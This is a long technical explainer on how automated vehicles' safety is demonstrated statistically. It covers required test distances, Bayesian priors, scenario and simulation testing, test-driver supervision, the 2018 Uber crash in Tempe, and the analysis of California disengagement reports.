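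A manufacturer can shorten the test by counting something more frequent than collisions. If a car sometimes brakes hard for no reason, and 1 in 50 of these events leads to a rear-end collision, then an authority that accepts 0.1 such collisions per million km can accept 5 false brakings per million km. The manufacturer can show that with 600,000 km free of false braking, instead of 30 million km free of collisions. ISO 21448 permits this kind of calculation, but somebody has to justify the 1 in 50, which will depend on the traffic and on how hard the car brakes.

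### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, gives the best-known estimate of how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles (about 440 million km), the distance the vehicles would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

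The calculation assumes that the vehicles and their conditions never change, that the risk is the same in every mile, and that nobody dies during the test. Demonstrating an improvement over human drivers is much harder. If the vehicles' true death rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to show it, according to a 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the automated vehicles about 43. Chance can shift a count of 43 by six or seven in either direction, so the fleets have to drive about this far before the difference of 11 can be distinguished from chance.

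Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distance needed, and that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions about safety.

Showing that a risk target has been met takes much less driving for crashes than for deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Bishop (2016) pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, so the number of crashes might be the better measure. He read RAND's graph as requiring about 1 million miles for crashes, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. The Michigan rate gives the same distance.

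| Event counted | Human rate | Clean distance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death (United States, 2013) | 0.0068 per million km | 440 million km |
| Crash (Michigan, 2016–2021) | 1.9 per million km | 1.6 million km |
| Collision (example fleet) | 1 per million km | 3 million km |

A manufacturer can realistically measure its vehicle's collision rate before a sale, but usually not its death rate. To draw conclusions about deaths, it has to assume that its vehicle's collisions are no more severe than those of human drivers. This is plausible if the vehicle mostly gets bumped from behind at traffic lights, but much less so if its rare errors happen at 130 km/h. Large driverless taxi services can accumulate distance much faster than test fleets, but only after somebody has allowed them to open.

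Car buyers also can't expect long tests for Level 3. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that a "similar amount" of real-world test driving as for current Level 2 systems "seems appropriate". But they also report that calculating the distance for a higher level in the same way as for Level 2 gives a figure no manufacturer could feasibly drive. Anyone who accepts the shorter test is therefore relying on other evidence.

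### Taking earlier evidence into account

The zero-event calculation ignores anything known about a vehicle before the road test. The vehicle's engineers may have verified the emergency-stop system, run millions of simulated trips and built similar vehicles that performed well. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account. The analyst begins with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible collision rate, and the test results then raise some of these probabilities and lower others.

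Nobody has well-founded probabilities for every possible rate, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient prior. When the test has no collisions, this choice can decide the result. A flat prior, which favours no rate over any other, requires the same 3 million km as the zero-event calculation. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians usually also consider uninformative, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only 1.9 million km. With the same test data, the example fleet therefore fails under the flat prior and passes under the Jeffreys prior.

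Zhao and colleagues propose *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid such accidents. The assessor states only what the evidence can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior that is consistent with it. For the example fleet it works as follows:

1. The engineers set a goal stricter than the benchmark, say 0.1 collisions per million km.
2. They justify a degree of confidence that the vehicle already meets the goal, say 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the proportion of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. The assessor also sets a lowest believable rate, because a tyre can burst on even the best vehicle.
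3. The method arranges the probabilities as unfavourably as these statements allow. It puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.1, because a better vehicle would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 10% just above 1, since a vehicle there misses the target but has the best chance of getting through the test undetected.
4. The analyst applies the test result. A vehicle with a rate of 0.1 has an 82% chance of driving 2 million clean km, and one with a rate of 1 has a 13.5% chance. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.737 and 0.0135. The first number is 98% of the total, so the assessor can be at least 98% confident that the rate is no higher than the benchmark.

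The fleet that failed the zero-event test now passes comfortably. The difference comes entirely from the 90%.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Confidence after 2 million clean km that the benchmark is met | Clean distance needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 0.8 million km |
| 50% | 86% | 3.3 million km |
| 10% | 40% | 5.7 million km |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for deaths. When the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets it needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

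For the example fleet to pass at 95%, the manufacturer has to justify about 76% confidence before the test. An assessor should examine that figure at least as strictly as the driving data. Zhao and colleagues think the best support would come from a simple safety system that is separate from the machine-learning software and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a system might only have to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until there is a standard way to convert expert knowledge into a prior. A flat prior seems the safer default when the manufacturer supplies both the knowledge and the conversion.

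Any prior must describe the same thing as the test, so the 90% must refer to the vehicle together with its test driver. It is easier to be confident about the pair, but the result then gives no new information about the vehicle alone.

The method also requires much more driving after a collision. Under the least favourable prior, any vehicle that meets the goal would then almost never crash, so the collision looks like proof that the vehicle does not meet it. If the assessor sets the lowest believable rate at 0.0001 per million km, a single collision raises the distance the example fleet needs from 0.8 million km to about 10 million. In Zhao and colleagues' example with 43 deaths, the required distance is 6.4 billion miles with a flat prior and 79 billion with the conservative method. These large figures depend partly on the lowest believable rate, which is hard to estimate.

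Choosing a cautious prior by intuition can backfire, because a prior that is pessimistic about one measure can be optimistic about another. Suppose an analyst wants the average collision rate to expect after only 100,000 clean km, reuses the prior from step 3 because it was the "worst case", and gets 0.18 per million km. That prior puts all the doubt just above 1 collision per million km. But a vehicle with a rate of about 10 would still have a 35% chance of a clean record over that distance, and it would do far more damage. Allowing for this possibility raises the expected rate to as much as 0.49. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of misuse always errs towards optimism, so the analyst has to find the worst prior again for each measure.

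### New software, old kilometres

Bishop's 100 cars need a year to drive a million miles, and a manufacturer is likely to update its software several times in that year. The calculations assume that the vehicle does not change, so strictly speaking, each update produces a new vehicle with no driving record.

Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, so the distance driven before an update may not show how safe the system is afterwards. Discarding that distance every time seems wasteful, though, since most updates change little. A falling rate of disengagements doesn't justify keeping it, because the latest update may break the trend. Zhao and colleagues suggest one argument for keeping it, that a simple safety system may prevent most of the collisions and stay the same while the driving software evolves. They call this only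 a first approximation, since new driving software makes new kinds of mistakes for the safety system to catch.

They also extend their conservative method to updates. The assessor must also justify a level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If that confidence is complete, all the old version's distance counts toward the new one. In their example, the old version has driven the necessary 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident in the update, the new version has to drive another 19 million miles. At 80%, it has to drive about 170 million.

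For the example fleet, with the same goal of 0.1 and the same 90% confidence in the old version, the method gives these distances:

| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Further clean distance needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | None |
| 90% | 1.3 million km |
| 80% | 2.2 million km |

At 80%, the update requires more driving than the 0.8 million km that the fleet would have needed in the first place. This is odd but correct, because the 0.8 million km relied on direct evidence that the vehicle met its goal, while for the new version the assessor has only a comparison with the old one. If the engineers can verify the new version as thoroughly as the old one, they should do that and use the result.

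A very long record for the old version can even increase the distance the new one must drive. If the old version had driven 50 million clean km, the new one would need about 3.8 million more, despite 99% confidence in the update. The long record suggests that the old version was much better than its goal, and in the worst case the new version is worse exactly when that is true. A real assessor would probably state more favourable prior beliefs after seeing such a record, but the result is still a useful warning against selling a new version on its predecessor's reputation.

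The same calculation applies when the manufacturer moves an unchanged vehicle to a new city. The manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by freezing the software for the final test, as in the example fleet, and selling that version, but updates after the sale raise the problem again.

### Scenario tests need statistics too

Because driving long distances is slow, manufacturers also test chosen scenarios, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, on a test track or in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that these tests need the same statistical discipline as tests based on distance driven. They say nobody can currently tell when a manufacturer has tested enough scenarios, or how much risk remains after the vehicle has passed them all.

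A list of passes says little about risk unless the assessor also knows how often each scenario occurs:

failure probability per scenario = sum over all types of (share of driving × failure probability in that type)

Suppose a vehicle fails 1 in 10 tests with a pedestrian stepping out, and 1 in 1,000 tests with a car cutting in. If pedestrians stepping out make up 1 in 10,000 of the scenarios the vehicle meets, and cut-ins make up 1 in 50, cut-ins will cause twice as many failures on the road. An engineer who looks only at the test results will fix the wrong problem first. Software companies have known about this mismatch between test results and failures in use for decades. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

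Scenario tests aren't always better at finding faults, either. Take a manufacturer that can afford 1,000 tests and divides them equally among ten types of scenario. If the vehicle has a fault that causes failures in 5% of cases of a type that makes up only 1 in 1,000 real scenarios, the scenario tests have a 99% chance of finding it, and 1,000 randomly chosen real scenarios have a 5% chance. But suppose the fault causes failures in 0.5% of cases of a type that makes up half of all driving. Then random driving has a 92% chance of finding it and the scenario tests only 39%, because they spend nine tenths of their effort elsewhere. (The numbers are made up, but the comparison follows Zhao and colleagues' model.)

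If the tests take place in simulation, the assessor also has to know how well the simulator predicts failures. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within 2 percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this only to 91%, so they have to improve the simulator. The check works because near misses are fairly common. With collisions, a few hundred road scenarios would almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produced a collision would appear to match the road tests perfectly.

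Liu and colleagues tried to provide both kinds of evidence in their two-part study of Autoware.Universe. They first tested the software on 14 driving skills, and it passed 6. It collided in 79% of the cases where somebody crossed the road away from a pedestrian crossing, but in under 3% of those where it had to turn left across traffic. To pass a skill, the software had to avoid a collision in every case tested, which should establish the skill with 95% confidence. That figure depends on their assumption that a vehicle which copes with one speed and gap will also cope with similar ones. This may not hold for software that fails abruptly.

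The overall crash rate came from *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous events more common in simulation and then corrects for it. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters, and the simulator makes it do so once in 10. Each dangerous cut-in then counts as a thousandth of one. If the vehicle crashes in 5% of these cut-ins, the corrected rate is 5 crashes per million encounters, the same rate the testers would eventually have found without the speed-up. About 3,500 simulated laps were enough to estimate Autoware's rate at 3.01 crashes per thousand miles.

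The correction removes the bias caused by speeding up the test, but it doesn't account for differences between the simulation and a real road. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but this is weaker evidence of realism than it seems because the method tunes their errors to match crash statistics. More seriously, the researchers gave Autoware the true position of every surrounding vehicle instead of making it interpret camera and radar data. Their estimate therefore leaves out every crash in which the software fails to detect something, including the silent failures that are most dangerous to a Level 3 buyer.

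## Running the supervised tests

Once the manufacturer knows its target and the distance, it needs routes, a fixed software version, test drivers, recording equipment, and a rule for when the drivers should take over. Most published guidance is about protecting the public during the tests. The main standard, J3018, is SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), which covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5 with a test driver on board. That edition draws on an earlier industry guide, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019). The AVSC guide doesn't cover how reliable the vehicle is, so a manufacturer could follow it carefully and still collect poor evidence.

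Manufacturers of Level 2 features have less guidance. The 2019 edition of SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5*, leaves out Levels 1 and 2. The Consortium's guide covers only Levels 4 and 5, and according to the AI Standards Hub, the UK government did not write its code of practice for driver-assistance systems. But a test driver's job is much the same at every level, so the same precautions make sense.

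### Routes, weather and software

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to first test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble each operational design domain. The manufacturer must also cover a minimum distance on public roads throughout that domain before it can apply to test without a driver.

A fleet could reach 2 million km by driving a 20 km loop 100,000 times. Its engineers would get to know every junction on the loop but would learn little about junctions one street away.

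The time of day can distort the results too. Take hypothetical software that makes 1 serious error per 10,000 km in daylight and 4 in the dark. If 5% of the test driving is in the dark, the test will show an average of 1.15 errors per 10,000 km. Buyers who do a quarter of their driving in the dark will experience an average of 1.75, about 50% more. The manufacturer can plan its test shifts to match the buyers' driving, or weight the results afterwards.

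Weighting only works if the fleet has driven far enough in each condition. If 1% of the example fleet's driving was in snow, it drove 20,000 km in snow. Even with no collisions over that distance, the 95% upper limit for snow is 150 collisions per million km. The manufacturer then has to drive more in snow, or exclude snow from the operational design domain and show that the car recognises snow.

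California requires the manufacturer to declare the software version in each test vehicle, but doesn't require it to drive the whole distance on one version. A manufacturer that freezes the software for the final test should also freeze the maps, sensor settings and anything else that affects the driving.

During development, when the software changes often, the Consortium recommends briefing test drivers at least once a day on what has changed and what the system still can't do. For example, a driver who learned last week that the car stops for temporary traffic lights needs to know if today's version no longer does.

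### Choosing and training the test drivers

In California, a test driver must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone in that time. The driver must also have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The Consortium adds a driving test, a drug test, a criminal background check and interviews about attitude. It wants people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail.

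Its training programme has four stages:

1. Trainees practise ordinary and defensive driving, including emergency manoeuvres, on a closed course.
2. They learn in a classroom how the vehicle's sensors work, where they fail, and how to tell whether the system is engaged.
3. Back on the closed course, they supervise the vehicle through scripted situations, and then through faults that the trainers introduce on purpose.
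4. They supervise it on public roads with an experienced colleague. The Consortium says trainers should never introduce faults there.

California's minimum training is similar but shorter. It includes behind-the-wheel instruction from an experienced driver and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. The manufacturer must match the training to the trainee's experience and the maturity of the system.

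The test driver's job becomes harder as the software improves. A driver who covers 200 km a day will see four serious errors a day if the software makes one every 50 km. If it makes one every 5,000 km, the same driver will wait five working weeks between errors and must stay equally ready throughout.

### Keeping the test driver attentive

The Consortium suggests starting with a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, and more frequent breaks on difficult routes. It also wants a written limit on working hours. It found no definitive research on limits for test drivers, so it lists American limits for other jobs: eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, ten hours for air traffic controllers, and eleven hours of driving for lorry drivers. These limits are probably too generous for someone who mostly watches, because steering helps keep a lorry driver alert.

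The Consortium recommends at least two people in the vehicle during early testing. One watches the road while the other watches the system's displays, takes notes and reports anything worrying. They should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle. A second person costs money, and the guide doesn't specify when a manufacturer can do without one. One reasonable condition would be that the driver no longer has to look at a screen or record anything while the vehicle is moving.

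The Consortium also recommends a system that monitors the driver's alertness and gaze. If the system can't warn the driver immediately, someone should review the recordings regularly. An immediate warning is better for safety, but the recordings are also useful as evidence. The earlier calculations used a miss probability of 1 in 100 for the example fleet's test drivers. If the recordings show those drivers reading messages, an assessor has good reason to doubt that figure.

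### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The system was driving, with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

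The system's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The software then reclassified her several times, each time discarding the history of her movements that it needed to predict her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving.

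Uber relied on the operator to deal with such errors. She had been operating the vehicle for about 19 minutes, and the interior camera showed her looking down towards the centre console. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, reports that she had put her phone there. The car was travelling at about 69 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg, just over 100 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 55 metres to stop from that speed. Herzberg would have been harder for a person to see at night than for a radar to detect, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

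The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators, and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber had banned operators from using their phones, but its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown violations. Some months before the crash, it had also reduced the number of people in each vehicle from two to one. A break every two hours wouldn't have helped an operator who was distracted after 19 minutes, but a second person or an immediate warning might have.

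Uber told the investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because it is the company's own claim about a case its engineers had studied closely. If the operator had been attentive, the original software error would probably have appeared in Uber's data as another disengagement.

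### When to take over

Test drivers need to be told when to take over, but published guidance is vague. The Consortium wants training that helps drivers take control "prior to a potentially unsafe condition", which could cover most of a city drive. The UK's *Code of practice: automated vehicle trialling* has called for a safety driver who monitors both the road and the vehicle and can resume control even if the system doesn't request it. According to the update history of *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the government updated the code in June 2026 to clarify the requirements for safety drivers, so anyone planning a UK trial should use the new wording.

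Suppose a test vehicle is approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h. Under an early rule, the test driver brakes if the vehicle hasn't started to slow down by 4 seconds before it would hit the queue. Under a late rule, the driver waits until 2 seconds before impact.

The early rule leaves the driver about 56 metres to stop, so even one who takes two seconds to react stops with 14 metres to spare. The late rule leaves only 28 metres. A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops about 4 metres short of the queue, but one who takes 1.2 seconds hits it at 22 km/h.

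Now suppose that the example fleet approaches 100,000 queues and other obstacles in its 2 million km. In 99,600 cases the software starts to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. In 380 cases it starts between 4 and 2 seconds before, and still stops safely. In the other 20, it has done nothing by the 2-second mark, and 10 of these would end in a collision if nobody took over. Suppose also that test drivers fail to prevent 1 in 100 of these collisions under the early rule and 1 in 10 under the late rule. (All of these figures are made up.)

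| | Early rule (4 seconds) | Late rule (2 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | 400 | 20 |
| Disengagements per million km | 200 | 10 |
| Late but safe stops that the test reveals | 0 | 380 |
| Collisions to expect | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of a record without collisions | 90% | 35% |

The software is identical in both columns, but the disengagement rate is 20 times higher under the early rule. An outsider who compared the two rates would conclude that one vehicle was far better than the other.

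Under the early rule, analysts also have to separate the 20 cases that the software might not have handled from the 380 that it would have, after the tests are over. The late rule separates them on the road but causes about one extra collision, and the people in the queue never agreed to take that risk.

The early rule is the better choice on public roads. On a test track, where the obstacle can be a foam dummy, engineers can let the software continue to the end and see what it does. Replaying a test in simulation can also recover some of the information lost under the early rule.

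A driver can't calculate seconds to impact in traffic, so the instruction has to be simpler. Most people can follow the rule "Brake if the car hasn't slowed by the point where you would have," which has them take over early. The manufacturer may want drivers to take over even sooner near children or cyclists, whose movements are harder to predict. It should put the rule in writing and keep it the same throughout the final test.

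An assessor should ask to see every version of the instruction that tells test drivers when to take control. A manufacturer under pressure to report fewer disengagements can do so by telling its drivers to wait a little longer, which makes the vehicle look safer while putting the public at greater risk. The assessor can also compare test drivers on the same route. If one takes control five times as often as another, they probably understand the instruction differently.

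### What the vehicle has to record

California requires a separate recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a form nobody can alter. The manufacturer must keep the data for three years. The data help to reconstruct crashes, but the example fleet has had none in its 2 million km, so a recorder triggered only by collisions would have saved nothing. The manufacturer also needs similar data from before and after every takeover, so that analysts can tell whether the cyclist actually swerved.

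| What to record | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|
| Software version, map version and settings | To keep driving on different versions apart |
| Camera, radar and other sensor data before and after the takeover | To reconstruct where everyone was |
| What the software detected, and the path it planned | To see whether it had noticed the hazard and was about to respond |
| The exact time of the takeover, and whether the driver steered, braked or pressed a button | To separate the driver's actions from the software's |
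| Video of the driver | To check attention and reaction time |
| The driver's own explanation, on the same day | To identify precautionary and routine takeovers |
| Distance driven by road type, light and weather | To compare the test with buyers' driving |

The recording has to preserve the path the software planned just before the takeover, because once the driver brakes, the software starts planning for a car that is already slowing down. The driver's explanation is useful but can be self-serving, since a driver who was slow to react may well describe the situation as harmless.

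The Consortium recommends documenting every unplanned intervention after each trip. For the final test, a random sample of ordinary driving is also worth saving. Without one, analysts can study only the moments that worried a test driver and will miss any error that nobody noticed.

### California's route from testing to sale

Under the rules California adopted in April 2026, a test driver must supervise the vehicle, be ready to take over, know the system's limits, and be able to drive safely in all the test conditions. The driver must also obey traffic law even while the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise. The manufacturer must certify each driver as competent and immediately remove any driver who no longer meets the requirements.

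The rules don't require a second person or a camera that checks the driver's attention, and they limit working hours only for drivers of heavy commercial vehicles. A manufacturer could therefore repeat much of the arrangement Uber used in Tempe unless the department objected to the manufacturer's safety case, which has to cover operational safety.

Each stage has its own permit, and the manufacturer must cover a minimum distance before it can apply for the next permit. Heavy vehicles here are goods vehicles rated at about 4.5 tonnes or more.

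| Stage | Who is in the driver's seat | Minimum for cars | Minimum for heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Test driver | 50,000 miles (80,000 km) | 500,000 miles (800,000 km) |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | A further 50,000 miles | A further 500,000 miles |
| Deployment | Depends on the product | None | None |

Low-speed vehicles need only 10,000 miles at each testing stage. Makers of heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles outside California if they submit the same reports for those miles. A carmaker must complete another 25,000 miles with a test driver before extending driverless testing to new areas, higher speeds or other road types.

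These distances are too short to show that a car meets a human benchmark. If a car completes 50,000 driverless miles without a collision, the 95% upper limit on its collision rate is about 37 per million km. A vehicle with 10 collisions per million km, ten times the example fleet's benchmark, would have a 45% chance of completing the driverless stage without a collision. The minimum distance can reveal a very high collision rate, but the safety case has to provide most of the evidence. The department may consult outside experts about the safety case and ask for more data.

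Under the adopted text of the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a car that needs a driver, which would include one with a Level 3 feature, qualifies with 50,000 miles of testing with a driver and skips the driverless stage. The department's own announcement, however, presents driverless testing as a step for every manufacturer. Skipping that stage is logical, since a Level 3 feature relies on a person in the driver's seat, but a manufacturer can meet the distance requirement without ever testing how a distracted person responds to a takeover request.

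## Sorting disengagements and reading their rates

After 2 million km, the example fleet has recorded no collisions but 400 disengagements. In some of these the test driver may have prevented a collision, while others happened for routine reasons, such as a lunch stop. Analysts have to separate the two kinds before they calculate a rate, because a combined total is a poor measure of how often either kind occurs.

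To keep the arithmetic simple, the comparison of early and late takeover instructions treated all 400 disengagements as drivers braking for obstacles. Real logs are more varied, so the example fleet has a more realistic mix of disengagements from here on.

### Sorting the log

Analysts can sort each disengagement in four steps:

1. They establish who ended automated driving. Time stamps matter here, because a driver who grabs the wheel half a second before a takeover request has found the problem without the system's help.
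2. They record why. The system may have detected a fault or reached the edge of its operational design domain. A driver may have acted because of danger, out of caution, for comfort, to change the route, or because a planned test called for it.
3. They check the recording for danger, whatever reason the driver gave. Was another road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road close enough for a mistake to cause a collision within the next few seconds?
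4. They check whether the system had noticed. The path it planned just before the takeover shows whether it had detected the hazard and was going to respond adequately.

Danger and caution are the hardest reasons to tell apart. A driver who takes over because of danger is responding to something that has already gone wrong, such as the car drifting towards a parked van. A cautious driver takes over before anything goes wrong, because he doubts that the car will cope. If a cyclist glances over her shoulder and the driver brakes, the recording may not show whether the car would have given her room.

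The third step catches safety problems that drivers' explanations make sound harmless. A driver may write "uncomfortable braking" after the car brakes sharply for a shadow. That description is fair if the road behind was empty, but if a lorry was following closely, the car nearly caused a rear-end collision. Similarly, a missed exit is a route problem unless the car swerved across two lanes to reach it.

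The example fleet's 400 disengagements sort as follows (all of the counts are invented):

| Who ended automated driving | Why | Number | Keep for examination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | It detected a fault | 20 | Yes |
| System | It reached the edge of its operational design domain | 40 | Yes |
| Driver | Danger | 40 | Yes |
| Driver | Caution, with a hazard nearby | 100 | Yes |
| Driver | Caution, with no hazard nearby | 30 | No |
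| Driver | Comfort | 50 | No |
| Driver | Route, or the end of a shift | 80 | No |
| Driver | Planned test | 40 | No |

The system started 60 disengagements and drivers started 340. Of the drivers' 340, 200 had no safety relevance. The other 140 and the system's 60 make 200 to examine.

The analysts keep all 60 of the system's disengagements, even those that went smoothly. A buyer would have received the same takeover requests, and the manufacturer needs to know what would happen if the buyer ignored one.

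For the 140 takeovers by drivers, the fourth step gives a more worrying result. In 90 cases the software had detected the hazard and planned an adequate response. In 30 it had detected the hazard but misjudged it, as Uber's software did in Tempe, and in 20 it had detected nothing. The last two groups make up 50 possible silent failures. Drivers cited danger in 20 of these and caution in the other 30, so an analyst who discarded every cautious takeover would lose most of them.

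A planned path doesn't establish what the software would have done. It might have corrected itself a second later, or braked too late despite planning to brake. The next step of the assessment is to replay the event to find out.

Discarding a dangerous event is a worse mistake than keeping a harmless one, because analysts waste only a little time replaying a harmless event, but nobody looks at a discarded one again. An independent assessor should therefore concentrate on the discarded events. Suppose the assessor re-sorts a random 50 of the 200 discarded events and finds no mistakes. At 95% confidence, as many as 10 of the 200 could still have been wrongly discarded. With so few events, the assessor might as well re-sort them all, and use sampling only for fleets that have thousands.

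### Dangers that nobody noticed

Zhao and colleagues point out that human supervision produces errors in both directions. Drivers take over when they don't need to, because they lack confidence in the car or dislike the ride. They also miss dangerous situations that the car has missed too. If luck prevents a collision, the log doesn't record these situations, so sorting its entries can't reveal them.

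The random sample of ordinary driving is the best check on this. Suppose the example fleet's analysts review 1% of the recordings, or 20,000 km, and find one occasion when the car pulled out in front of a motorcyclist and nobody reacted. That suggests about 100 such events in the whole test, half the number of disengagements kept for examination. But an estimate based on one event is very uncertain, and the real number could be from about 3 to more than 500. Software can search all the recordings for signs of trouble, such as another vehicle braking hard nearby, and give the analysts more possible events to review.

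### What researchers could learn from California's reports

Most public research on disengagements uses the reports that California required from 2014. California DMV's earlier *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* required a company to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started each disengagement. The company also had to describe the cause, including the weather, the traffic and any roadworks, in language a non-technical person could understand.

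This covers the first two sorting steps, at least if the company describes the cause honestly. The report didn't have to include recordings or the software's planned path, so outsiders couldn't do the other two steps. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, counted takeovers that followed a warning together with those the driver started. He thought some were probably precautions and that nothing would have happened without them, but the reports didn't contain enough information to identify these, so he had to include them all.

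The amount of data also varied widely by company. Twenty companies reported for 2017, and Merkel found only two that had driven far enough in California to study. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had covered more than 1.4 million miles since 2014. Cruise, owned by General Motors, had covered about 141,000 since 2015. None of the others had reached 10,000 miles.

Even a simple average of the state's figures can mislead, because the mix of testing with and without a safety driver changes from year to year. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) reports 9.07 million miles for the year to November 2023, 5.80 million of them with a safety driver. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports 4.50 million miles for the next year, 3.95 million of them with a safety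 driver.

Suppose that safety drivers took over once every 5,000 miles in both years and that driverless vehicles never disengaged. Dividing all disengagements by all miles would give one per 7,800 miles in the first year and one per 5,700 in the second. The rate would appear to rise by 37%, though neither the software nor the drivers had changed. An analyst can avoid this mistake by dividing by supervised miles only.

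The reports left out a lot of driving. They didn't cover simulation, private roads, testing in other states, or anything below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Companies also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature vehicles could drop out of the data as they entered service. The department says the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

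### Fitting a curve to a falling rate

Disengagements usually become rarer as a company improves its software. Banerjee and co-authors, cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that the rate fell as total distance grew over three years of road tests, although the manufacturers still missed their own targets. Extending this trend gives an estimate of when a vehicle will be good enough, but that estimate may be unreliable.

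Software engineers have tools for this called *reliability growth models*. The idea is that each failure reveals a fault, the engineers try to fix it, and the next failure therefore takes longer to arrive. One of the best-known is the *Musa–Okumoto model*, which assumes that every failure found reduces the failure rate by the same percentage:

rate after n failures = starting rate × e^(−θ × n)

Here θ (theta) is roughly the share of the rate that each failure removes. Since the rate also determines how quickly new failures arrive, the total after a given distance follows:

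expected failures in d km = (1 / θ) × ln(1 + starting rate × θ × d)

Take a new prototype that disengages every 100 km at first, and suppose that each disengagement lets its engineers cut the rate by 1%.

| Distance driven since the start | Expected disengagements so far | Average distance between disengagements now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0 | 100 km |
| 100,000 km | 240 | 1,100 km |
| 1 million km | 462 | 10,100 km |
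| 10 million km | 691 | 100,100 km |

Early progress is quick because failures are frequent and engineers learn something from each one. Later, every tenfold improvement requires about ten times the distance. These models are good for helping a manager estimate how much more testing the company must pay for.

They describe a vehicle that keeps changing, so they don't apply to the example fleet's final test, which uses one software version. The disengagement rate in that test should stay roughly constant. If the first million km produced 250 disengagements and the second 150, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop, and better software couldn't explain it because the software didn't change. Either the routes became easier or the drivers became more relaxed, and the assessor should find out which.

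### How well the models forecast Waymo and Cruise

Merkel fitted the Musa–Okumoto model and the *Gompertz model* to both companies' data. In the Gompertz model, failures arrive slowly at first, speed up as testers learn where to look, and then become rarer. The Musa–Okumoto model fitted much better, scoring about 2.5 on Merkel's measure of error for each company, while the Gompertz model scored 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. This makes sense, since test drivers don't need months of practice to discover problems such as a prototype being unable to handle a roundabout.

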